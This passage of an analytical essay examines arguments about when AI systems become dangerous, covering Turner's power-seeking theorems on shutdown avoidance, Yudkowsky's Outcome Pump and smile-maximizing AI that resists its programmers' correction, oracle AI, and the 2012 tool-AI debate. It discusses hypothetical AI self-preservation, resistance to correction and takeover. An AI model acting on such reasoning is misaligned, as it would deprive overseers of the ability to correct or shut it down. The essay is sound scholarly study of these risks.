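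It is less clear what it takes for a system to have the drives at all. In an informal passage, they say that a machine built to maximize paperclips will have a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. This is the same modest foresight that Omohundro's argument required. But the agent in their model always finds the best plan. They admit that this amounts to assuming it is "more or less omniscient", and that the model is not suited to working out when a real, limited agent would start to behave this way.

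They therefore say explicitly that the question of when the drives become dangerous remains open. They can say what a limited agent would be likely to do "if it could figure out how to do so", but not how capable it must be to figure that out. They also make agency a condition. They say the model concerns powerful autonomous agents that try to maximize a specific utility function, and they list not building such agents as one way to avoid the danger.

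Their theorems are about acquiring resources and give less direct support to the drive for self-protection. The agent in their model is not part of the world it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely, for example by having the agent lose all its useful actions when a region enters a certain state.

They also describe their subject as "extremely capable (potentially superintelligent)" systems. The proofs require only that the agent find the best plan in its own world, not that it be more intelligent than humans. In a small enough world, such as the six bits above, a very simple program can do that.

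### Four ways to end up

Shutdown is central to the next attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and its actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

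A small example illustrates one of their results. Suppose an agent can shut down immediately, or stay on and go to any one of three other places, where it will remain forever. Each of these four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution. If the agent cares only about the long run, it should go wherever the reward is highest. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best in three draws out of four.

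This happens even if the agent doesn't value survival, because shutdown is only one of four possible endings. If there were 99 other endings, staying on would be best 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can still reach thousands of outcomes, so going right is best under most reward functions.

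Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is better in the other 18. When they say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements like these.

The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next step will compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the next state if it stays on. If both rewards come from the same distribution, it will prefer shutdown half the time.

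### The strongest possible ability condition

Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent "highly intelligent agents". An optimal policy never makes a mistake, so no agent could be more capable. They note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and they make "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

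But "optimal" means optimal in a particular environment. In the example with four end states, a few lines of code that pick the largest of four numbers are enough to be optimal. Optimality is also a sufficient but not necessary condition in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show what imperfect agents will do.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues explain why an agent's limits still matter. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an optimal agent could obtain across many reward functions. They note that this can give odd results, because anyone *could* choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery.

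They therefore imagine an agent choosing between two doors. The left door leads to two end states that are easy to find. The right door leads to three, but two require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An optimal agent has more power if it goes right, because it can reach all three end states. A limited agent will almost certainly never discover two of them, so it has more power if it goes left. The limited agent's power increases as it learns more about its environment, even if nothing else changes. The chess robot whose possible actions didn't include blocking the switch was in a similar position.

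Turner and colleagues say much less about humans. They expect agents that maximize average reward to stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", but in the four-ending example nobody tries to shut the agent down. They write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies tend to take power away from others. The theorem gives a reason to avoid shutdown but doesn't show when avoiding it would lead to catastrophe.

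*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds the missing conflict with humans. In its model, an AI with a misaligned goal will try to avoid shutdown for almost any reward function, but confronting humans is worthwhile for the AI only past a threshold. That threshold depends on how much the AI values future reward and how likely humans are to shut it down, among other things. The paper repeats Shulman's comparison using the same kind of mathematics as Turner's.

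### What the counting leaves out

Turner and colleagues wanted to answer critics who suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. They mention Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, among others. The theorem answers that suspicion well, since the number of available endings produces the tendency without any instinct. This does not settle whether the theorem supports a prediction about real AI systems.

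One difficulty is that engineers don't assign rewards at random. An engineer who wants a machine to accept shutdown will look for one of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown and ignore the other 18. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That is plausible, but counting arrangements doesn't show how hard it is for an engineer to find a good one.

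The proportions also depend on how one counts the endings. If the four-ending example counted shutdowns in the morning, afternoon and night separately, it would have three endings in which the machine shuts down and three in which it stays on. Staying on would then be best for only half of goals, even though the machine hadn't changed. To say that staying on is best for 75% of goals, one needs a reason to count the endings one way and not another.

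Even in their own terms, more power isn't always better. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a route with power 3/4 and one with power 2/3, and the route with more power is optimal with probability only 1/3. For most goals, keeping the extra option open is a detour. The case for avoiding shutdown is stronger than the case for acquiring power in general, because an agent can't reach any other state after a permanent shutdown.

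### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the assumption of optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that changing an agent's settings can change which outcome it brings about. Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry would make him choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple would make him choose the apple. Every setting that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to fruit, so at least twice as many settings lead to fruit as to death.

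The agent doesn't need to choose well. The same reasoning works for an agent that always picks the outcome it values *least*, and Turner and Tadepalli show that it also works for one that picks an outcome at random. Another of their examples is an agent with a setting from 1 to 6 that chooses death only if the setting is 1. This agent is essentially a die, and a die doesn't try to avoid landing on 1. The theorem is broad partly because it requires so little of the agent, and for the same reason it can't show that an agent has a drive in Omohundro's sense.

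The tendency also depends on what the agent is choosing between. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder prevents death. An agent whose settings determine just its first action will usually take one of the other four and die. The tendency favours survival only if the settings determine where the agent *ends up* and the agent can get there.

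An algorithm's ability therefore matters again here. Turner and Tadepalli discuss DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 that explores too poorly to leave the game's first room. Rewarding it for treasure in other rooms makes no difference, because it never finds any. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to go after whichever treasure its designers reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

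They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. In 2022, they considered it safe to train an agent to complete a task, because such agents couldn't learn anything as complicated as staying on against their designers' wishes. They write that real agents "have to be sufficiently intelligent" before a change of reward can lead them to seek power, which makes sufficient intelligence a necessary condition. This is a much clearer condition for when the danger starts than the "sufficiently advanced" in Omohundro's abstract, although they don't say how intelligent is sufficient.

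Their condition is also stricter than the one for Omohundro's chess robot. That robot could work out that blocking its switch was worth trying even if it would probably fail. An agent that can't plan, and learns only from the rewards it has received, has to succeed at least occasionally during training to learn that blocking the switch leads to more reward. It needn't be stronger than humanity to succeed, since the obstacle in training might be no harder to overcome than a locked door in a video game.

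## What kind of system did Yudkowsky's writings up to 2008 describe as dangerous?

Seven years before Omohundro's 2008 paper, Yudkowsky (2001) asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* how to build AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, which he called "Friendly AI". He applied the term to systems that have reached the point of "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", and to all systems beyond it. This threshold is low because a system must have goals and be able to plan for them in the real world, not just on a chessboard, but doesn't have to be as intelligent as a person. He also refers in passing to AIs "intelligent enough to need Friendliness", which implies that some AIs are not.

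Most of Yudkowsky's discussion still concerns machines far more capable than people, because he wants AI designers to be cautious in the way a bridge builder is. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income would assume half the expected traffic, but the builder should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, he thinks AI designers should lean towards discussing an AI with its own nanotechnology (machinery that assembles things molecule by molecule) over one that runs a city's traffic. A design that stays safe with that much power would probably also be safe directing traffic, but the reverse may not be true.

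Yudkowsky treats the traffic AI as dangerous too, though it could kill fewer people. He writes that it holds "only" the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, and the quotation marks are his. He adds that, on a strict calculation, a 0.1% chance of the more powerful AI should count for as much as the certainty of the traffic AI. The figures roughly match, since about six billion people were alive in 2001 and 0.1% of them is six million.

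He also concentrated on very strong machines because he expected them. His default scenario was a single "seed AI", designed to improve itself, that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours and at least potentially gains "nearly absolute physical power". In the 2001 text he therefore used superhuman power both as a safety margin and as a forecast, and someone who rejects the forecast can still accept the safety margin.

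In Yudkowsky's account, a machine needs both great power and a goal that leaves out something people care about to cause a catastrophe. He argued that people have an evolved tendency to abuse power, but that an AI needn't have one and could hold unlimited power without using it in any way that people would find obnoxious. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy for the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from its power alone. A sufficiently powerful AI could fill the future with enormous cheesecakes, but it would do so only if it also had a motive to.

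### Ten bits and twenty bits

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warned readers that he was still calling his subject an Artificial Intelligence, although "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The second term conveys the system's power without suggesting a humanlike mind.

In 2008 Yudkowsky measured optimization power in bits, as $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose someone wants ten coins to land heads and they all do. Only one of the 1,024 ways the coins can land is this good, so the result counts as $-\log_2(1/1024) = 10$ bits of optimization. Twenty coins can land in 1,048,576 ways, so twenty heads count as 20 bits. *Optimization*, Yudkowsky's post of September 2008, also gives 20 bits for hitting a target that is one in a million. Each additional bit means the target is half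 as large.

In the same post, Yudkowsky states a condition for harm more plainly than Omohundro ever did. He writes that an AI with only a very weak ability to steer the future towards what it prefers "will not be able to much benefit or much harm humanity". This makes power necessary only for harm to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't rule out the traffic AI killing pedestrians.

Just before this, Yudkowsky calls the notion of a "powerful optimization process" "necessary and sufficient" to a discussion of AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He is claiming that the discussion needs this concept, not that every powerful process will cause a disaster. A machine that wiped out humanity would do the same harm whether or not someone would have called it merely mechanical and "not really intelligent".

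The number of bits doesn't determine how dangerous a system is. A ten-digit pocket calculator can display $10^{10}$ different numbers, and when it multiplies two five-digit numbers, only one of them is correct. By this measure, each multiplication counts as about 33 bits, compared with 20 bits for getting twenty heads in a row.

Yudkowsky has two replies to such cases. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he says there is no point in describing something as an optimizer if a simpler description predicts it just as well. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. He also defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so great skill at one narrow task doesn't count for much. The chess programs that seemed to be counterexamples to Omohundro's argument lacked this breadth across domains. The harm condition likewise refers to steering *the future*,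 so it doesn't cover a calculator, which controls only its display.

Nobody can count the world's possible futures, and Yudkowsky admits that exact measurement is impossible for the vast majority of real problems. A machine that takes control of a continent has hit a very small target, but nobody can work out beforehand that, say, 300 bits will be enough to do it.

The word "efficient" also distinguishes intelligence from power. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing a process's power by the resources it uses. Natural selection produced the butterfly, which no engineer could build, but he calls the process stupid by human standards because it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time. His condition for harm mentions only power, so a process could meet it without being intelligent.

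### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a powerful device with no mind, the Outcome Pump, which contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the device is connected to ten coins and set to produce ten heads, the user will see ten heads, because it resets time after any other result, and so it exerts 10 bits of optimization without planning anything.

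The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't understand English, so he shows its scanner a photograph of her and sets the Pump to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it is built to make it extremely unlikely that anyone presses the button. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him.

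The danger depends on the Pump's power. Suppose the next few minutes could go in 1,000 equally likely ways. In 974 of them, the mother stays inside and dies. In 20, a firefighter carries her out alive. In 5, she falls from a window and is killed, and in 1, the gas main explodes and throws her farther than she gets in any other case. The wish is always for her to be as far from the centre of the building as possible.

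| How strong the Pump is | Futures it leaves possible | Power | Chance that she survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | All 1,000 | 0 bits | 2% |
| Strong enough to reach the best 26 | Rescue, fall or explosion | 5.3 bits | 77% |
| Strong enough to reach the best 1 | Explosion only | 10 bits | 0% |

A weak Pump greatly helps a user who wishes for his mother to get out of a burning building, because most ways of getting out involve being rescued. Given the same wish, a stronger Pump kills her in an explosion, because its extra power lets it reach a future that satisfies the wish better than anything he had in mind. If he rules out explosions, she falls from the window, as she does in Yudkowsky's story. Yudkowsky thinks such patches never end, because a safe wish would have to contain everything the user values.

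The Pump can't reliably produce very unlikely outcomes, because the time machine is likely to break down first. Suppose it breaks down in one history in a million. A broken machine can't reset anything, so those histories survive along with the ones in which the user gets the requested outcome. The Pump would then deliver ten heads in a row about 99.9% of the time, but it would break down about 99.9% of the time if the user asked for something with a one-in-a-billion chance. This failure rate limits the Pump to roughly 20 bits, or outcomes with about a one-in-a-million chance.

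At the start of the story, Yudkowsky says there are three kinds of genies: those that will safely do what you *should* wish for, those for which no wish is safe, and those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". His warning therefore doesn't apply to weak genies. He writes that a more powerful genie could move the mother away from the building by flinging her out of the solar system, and that a more intelligent one could find a method neither he nor the reader would think of.

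In 2001, Yudkowsky distinguished goal-oriented *behaviour* from goal-oriented *cognition*. A thermostat that switches on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72 has goal-oriented behaviour, since it moves the room towards a particular temperature. Goal-oriented cognition requires a mind that represents how the world is and how it should be, and chooses actions by predicting their results. The Pump has only the behaviour. The story therefore meets the agency condition only if agency doesn't require predictions and plans, and by that standard a thermostat meets it too.

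The user dies because the Pump erases the histories in which he presses the button, which it does without predicting that he will reach for it. His death looks like something a machine would arrange to escape correction, but as with Omohundro's insects, the outcome looks planned because the alternatives were removed.

This story is limited evidence about AI. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky points out that its main example isn't an AI and says the story was meant to show how much information it takes to specify human values. The story shows that the argument about wishes requires only selection power and a badly specified target, but it doesn't show that he expected real AIs to be mindless.

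Unlike the time machine in the story, a real machine can't try out every history and erase the bad ones. To bring about a very unlikely future, it must usually predict which actions would lead there, so great power in a real machine probably does require something like intelligence. This doesn't settle whether such power also requires a goal about the outside world.

### Smiles and tanks

The 2008 chapter describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that designers teach AIs to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and reward the AIs for producing it. Yudkowsky asks what would happen as such an AI became more powerful.

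At first, the AI's programmers are smarter than it is and can change its code without its consent. It can make people smile only by doing useful work for them, so it does. Later, it is smarter than any human and has its own nanotechnology, so it can get far more of what it recognises as smiles by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The programmers would like to correct it, but it may resist, and if it does, it will probably win because it is smarter than they are.

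Throughout, the AI's goal is whatever its training taught it to recognise as smiles, and its growing power adds options that nobody has tested. The problem therefore starts early, when the AI learns the wrong goal, but the harm comes only once it has superhuman ability. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone in the meantime, because it has no reason to hide its plans as long as helping people is still its best plan. In 2001, though, Yudkowsky had also advised designers to assume that an AI that tried to hide unfriendly thoughts would probably succeed.

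In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety method that works only because the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs. He wrote that such methods may do very well in the short term but will fail utterly in the long term.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky uses a story about a small neural network to show how a machine could learn the wrong goal. The US Army wants a program that can detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers train a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly classifies all the test photographs, which it hasn't seen before. But the Pentagon finds that it does no better than chance on new photographs. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty woods on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may never have happened, but says that failures of this type are a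 real concern for people who build neural networks.

The network in this story has no plan and couldn't overpower anyone. Can a writer who thinks only powerful systems are dangerous still use it as an illustration?

Yudkowsky's use of the story is consistent with his harm condition in *Optimization* if that condition applies to catastrophe. The network and the smile-seeking AI both learned something that matched what their makers wanted in every case the makers checked, but not in others. Neither needed much ability to make this mistake, though a system would need much more for the mistake to matter against people's wishes.

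Yudkowsky's story about a neural network that was trained to recognise tanks but learned to detect the weather would be irrelevant if only a superintelligence could learn the wrong thing. The story therefore implies that weak systems can show the same fault. Anyone who cites small networks' failures must also accept that their successes can be informative. If the network had gone on recognising tanks in fog, snow and deserts, that would have been some evidence that training can teach a machine what its makers meant. Getting the researchers' own test photographs right would be much weaker evidence, because a weather detector would do that too.

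Hibbard replied that the comparison with the tank network doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. By 2004, he had replaced his first proposal with a two-layer one, in which people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the AI's idea of happiness, and that idea would guide its actions. This improves on a network that stops learning after training, because the AI can learn from someone telling it that a tiny picture of a face isn't a happy person. But the correction works only as long as the agreement comes from people who are free to disagree. An AI that can manufacture smiles could presumably learn to manufacture agreement, so Yudkowsky's worry still applies to an AI strong enough to do that.

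### Does a question-answerer need goals?

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that even a superintelligence that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He says people often suggested such an "Oracle AI" to him as a way to avoid the danger of a powerful machine with a bad goal by building one with no goal.

1. Of all the possible answers to a hard question, very few are right.
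2. A machine that regularly finds the right ones is hitting a very small target, so it must be a powerful optimization process.
3. To hit the target, the machine has to choose efficient ways of solving problems, gather information and improve its own code.
4. It makes these choices in pursuit of a goal, which is to answer questions.
5. A process that is much more powerful than people and doesn't share their values is frightening, "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'".

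The last step sets a condition for harm, that the process be much more powerful than people, and a condition on its goals. The earlier steps are supposed to show that a good enough oracle must have a goal.

A machine can give right answers without deciding how to think. The calculator hits its 33-bit target because the people who designed its circuits made the decisions beforehand. Yudkowsky writes that when someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you aren't aware of wanting anything, but you depend on a brain and a "highly optimized watch". The watch also gives the right answer, and its maker did the optimizing. In *Optimization*, he calls the Toyota Corolla an *optimized* object because its designers hit a tiny target among all possible arrangements of its atoms, and this doesn't imply that the car itself has a goal.

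Step 2 needs more support, because the optimization required to hit a small target could have happened earlier and in something else. Yudkowsky rules this out by describing an oracle that raises *itself* to superintelligence by rewriting its own code. That oracle has to make choices about how to think. If engineers or an automatic training process had improved the oracle instead, the argument wouldn't show that the finished oracle has a goal of improving itself.

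His argument is much stronger when the question is new. Nobody can store the proof of an unproved theorem in the oracle in advance, so the oracle must search for it, judging which lines of reasoning look promising and abandoning the rest. It is reasonable to call finding the proof a goal. But a chess program searches lines of play in the same way, and it has no goal concerning its power supply. The goal of finding a proof becomes a goal about the outside world only if the oracle can represent the outside world as a means of finding the proof. "Gather information" can mean rereading the axioms or, if the oracle knows about universities and has a way to reach them, breaking into a university's computers.

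Yudkowsky therefore argues for agency in the weak sense, which covers thermostats, but assumes it in the strong sense. This step from weak to strong is easy to see in *Oracle AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry. It summarizes him as arguing that an oracle must have used some method to select correct beliefs from many incorrect ones, and that this is "by definition" an optimization process with a goal. One can define "goal" that way, but we can't tell from the definition whether the oracle will try to stop someone from unplugging it.

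In 2001, Yudkowsky had offered a different argument for the same conclusion. He wrote that any real-world AI would use goal-oriented cognition. As an alternative, he considered an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. He argued that its actions would cancel one another out and that, if it could modify itself, it would soon destroy its own mind. This argument works against an AI that chooses alphabetically, but a system that learned to map questions to answers needn't be incoherent, and he didn't consider one there.

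Yudkowsky also replies to people who "quibble about terminology" that the optimization pressure must be there whatever one calls it. If his argument requires only that pressure, the oracle resembles the Outcome Pump, and some of the dangers in *Dreams of Friendliness* do require nothing more. He worries about people using powers they could never have invented, and asks whether the oracle considers the consequences of its answers or cares about them as people do. An oracle with no goals would do neither. If you asked it how to get your mother out of the building, it might give you accurate instructions for blowing up the gas main. But you would have to carry them out yourself, so you would have a chance to notice what was wrong with them.

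Other dangers in the post require a machine that acts on a goal. Some people suggested telling the oracle to have no effect on the world except through its answers, and assigning infinitely bad utility to any other effect. Yudkowsky points out that a spinning hard drive slightly moves things outside the computer, and that these effects can grow. The oracle would therefore break the rule just by existing, so every action would be infinitely bad and the rule would give it no reason to prefer one to another.

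Yudkowsky leaves open the possibility of a safe oracle, but says that giving it the right goal would be a "big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". He adds in a comment that he reconsiders the idea every year or so because Bostrom thinks it might be important. The question of how searching for an answer differs from wanting something from the world was still unresolved when Karnofsky raised the subject of tool AI in 2012.

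### How much depends on speed

Yudkowsky always describes dangerous power in relative terms: the machine is more powerful than you, its programmers or humanity. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated in a series of blog posts whether one machine would get so far ahead. Hanson accepted that machines might bring much faster growth, but he expected many machines and companies to share in it by trading with and learning from one another. Yudkowsky expected a fast, *local* jump, in which one self-improving AI leaves everyone else behind.

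The word "local" mattered because Yudkowsky's harm condition depends on how fast an AI improves relative to everyone else. Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of everyone else's combined ability, so that it needs about 20 doublings to catch up. If it doubles every week and everyone else stands still, it catches up in 20 weeks. If everyone else doubles every two weeks, it takes 40. If everyone else doubles as often as it does, it never catches up, however fast it improves. An AI can therefore become extremely capable by present standards and still not meet the harm condition, because its rivals have improved too.

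In "What Core Argument?", Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as a single AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week. He thought this was far faster than most AI researchers or specialists in economic growth would consider plausible. Yudkowsky replied with a list of his positions, "What I Think, If Not Why", which said that the argument didn't need a week and that a jump over two years would do just as well. In the example above, the AI would then have to double its advantage over everyone else about every five weeks, which is still very fast but not impossible.

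So the default catastrophe depends heavily on one system pulling ahead of the others, and less on how quickly it does so. If no system pulls ahead, a machine with a bad goal may do better by trading with people than by attacking them, as in Shulman's comparison. Yudkowsky recognised this possibility in 2001, when he listed the claim that an AI must cooperate with humans to survive, whatever its goals, among the assumptions that a cautious forecaster would make but a cautious designer should not. He also did not think that having many AIs would necessarily be safe, and he told designers to assume that one unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", could severely damage humanity.

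In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could make a large jump. The assumption is cautious, it discourages people from building an AI they don't understand, and he thinks large jumps are probable. Hanson's evidence about economic growth could show that such jumps are improbable, but it wouldn't make a design that fails after a jump any safer to build.

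## Did the 2012 tool-AI exchange turn on power or on goals?

In 2011 Karnofsky was deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's institute was then called. He discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, and the two then argued by email for six weeks. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). It contains early versions of most of what Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued in public a year later. It also takes up a question that *Dreams of Friendliness* had left open, whether a machine can be very good at finding answers without wanting anything from the world.

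### A program that predicts and prints

On the phone, Karnofsky said that if a computer can work out what would follow from different actions, its designers can have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn replied that working out the answer has to be safe too, because a carelessly designed system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check the answer.

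Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic practically overnight, by following procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. If people came to understand how to turn data into predictions, they could program that in the same way, and the computer would never have to rewrite its own code. Tallinn hadn't considered this case. A day later he divided such oracles into three kinds, mainly by how much they could do with their own code:

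1. The oracle can't predict what changes to its code and hardware would do. Tallinn thought it would then be no more powerful than its creators.
2. It can predict this better than its developers can, and it makes the changes, becoming more powerful each time.
3. It could come up with improvements to itself but doesn't make them.

Tallinn at first assumed that the third oracle would need a protective mechanism to hold it back. Karnofsky answered with a two-line program that computes a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then prints it. He couldn't see what there was to hold back. Tallinn agreed, and changed his description so that the oracle might refrain from improving itself for any reason, including lacking the "drive" to do so. He still thought the second case more likely, but he had accepted that a machine could be better at programming than its makers and have none of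 Omohundro's drives.

His remaining worry was that someone could easily supply what was missing. Suppose a short "master" program repeatedly queries the oracle for packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The oracle still only answers questions and the master program is far too simple to plan anything, but together they pursue a goal with all of the oracle's ability.

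Karnofsky agreed that his program would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more afraid of a person using it to take over the world than of someone connecting it to a harmful goal. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you manage to connect the two, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that.

Tallinn then remarked in passing that any "powerful optimizer (which AGI is)" would be safe only if it settled for enough of what it was pursuing and had limited contact with its surroundings. With the words in brackets, he assumed the point in dispute. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is certainly an optimizer in the weak sense that also covers a pocket calculator, but Karnofsky's program doesn't obviously try to bring about any state of the world.

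Tallinn argued that an oracle might have the implicit goal of maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and that almost every AI system contains parts that maximize something. As a test, he proposed asking oracle designers what prevents the oracle from doing damage while it works on a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, given that it "obviously prefers a future where that question is answered". Karnofsky said this was a reasonable question for someone who already worried that their oracle was unsafe. He was right to be unimpressed by "obviously prefers", because they were arguing about whether the program prefers anything.

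Tallinn's best argument was that Karnofsky's machine was either a narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. A narrow AI would be safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. An oracle in disguise would seem safe because they were imagining only narrow uses for it. Karnofsky wouldn't accept that the machine was narrow, so Tallinn proposed treating it as better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. He thought reprogramming itself would then "clearly occur to it as a possible action". Karnofsky replied that the machine might suggest this but had no way to do it.

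Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed on how powerful the machine would be, but they still disagreed. Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's view as three claims: that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. He gave all three being true less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%. The second claim is about how the machine works, while the other two are about what people would choose to build and do. Karnofsky thought that much of the disagreement came down to intuitions about those choices.

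### Karnofsky's missing premise

GiveWell decided not to recommend the institute, and Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why. He began with his own summary of the institute's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will create a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
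2. It will probably have a utility function and try to maximize it.
3. Its intelligence will make it so powerful that humans can't stop it from reshaping the world.
4. Humans value only a tiny part of what is possible, so the utility function will lead to disaster unless its designers take great care.

The second step is a condition about agency, and the third is a condition about harm. Karnofsky stated them in separate sentences, so it is easy to see that one could accept either without the other. He argued against the agency condition.

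Karnofsky's tool and agent differ by one instruction. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, based on a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a user, showing the action, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. Because the first instruction is identical, the tool can plan exactly as well as the agent, so Karnofsky was not proposing to make AI safe by keeping it weak.

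Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky wrote that no single quantity drives the program, so nothing would lead it to trick anyone, even though one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour. He made a similar point about Watson, the IBM computer that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It played as an agent, but its operators could just as easily have had it list its top answers with a score for each. Since practically all software could run this way, he thought people should expect AGI to run this way too.

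He distinguished a tool AI from an oracle AI. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a hostile agent that people hoped to keep in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. He did not consider a tool trapped, because it would not be trying to get out.

Karnofsky complained that the institute had never argued for the second step. When he asked for arguments, people sent him to Muehlhauser and Salamon, who dealt with oracles by citing a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. He read that paper as assuming that an oracle was an "agent trapped in a box". People also sent him to Omohundro, whose definition of AI already requires goals. This doesn't make Omohundro's argument invalid, but nobody can use it to show that AGI will have goals.

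Karnofsky also wasn't sure that an AGI would be as powerful as the institute expected, or that a very powerful one would attack people instead of negotiating. He noted that humans are enormously more intelligent than mosquitoes and don't care about their welfare, but haven't managed to eradicate them. Humans might well prefer an honest deal with mosquitoes, he added, if one were possible. This is close to Shulman's comparison between attacking and cooperating. But Karnofsky listed these doubts as minor, and wrote that he would find the institute's case strong if they were the only objections.

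He also raised an objection about timing, which he did treat as major. He expected specialized AI tools to change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory about AGI written in 2012 would be useless. Neither this objection nor the one about tools depends on AGI being weak.

Karnofsky also tried to rule out two ways that carrying out the tool's first instruction might involve action. First, a program might have to collect data to score its options. He replied that a tool works with the data it has, perhaps with a few safe, predetermined ways of looking things up, and that it can recommend collecting more. Second, a program might improve itself. He thought people could put a tool through an improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool.

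Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that each of Karnofsky's complaints was either correct or a mistake that the institute had not yet clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group.

### Why a planner can't check every plan

Yudkowsky (2012) answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He defended the second step mostly by arguing that a sufficiently capable planner is hard to make safe whether or not anyone calls it a tool, rather than by repeating that a powerful system needs goals.

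Yudkowsky started from a longer program that Karnofsky had written out for Tallinn. It goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcome according to what the user wants, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no planner can go through all possible actions. Even a route finder takes shortcuts. A fast one might guarantee only that its route is within, say, 20% of the best. If the quickest drive takes 50 minutes, it could offer one that takes an hour.

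His other example was the Rubik's Cube. Each of its six faces can turn in three ways, which gives 18 possible moves at every step. That makes $18^{20}$, or about $10^{25}$, sequences of twenty moves, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years. Yudkowsky wrote that it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions with the planning ability they were born with. People found them by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that solves it quite differently from a human brain.

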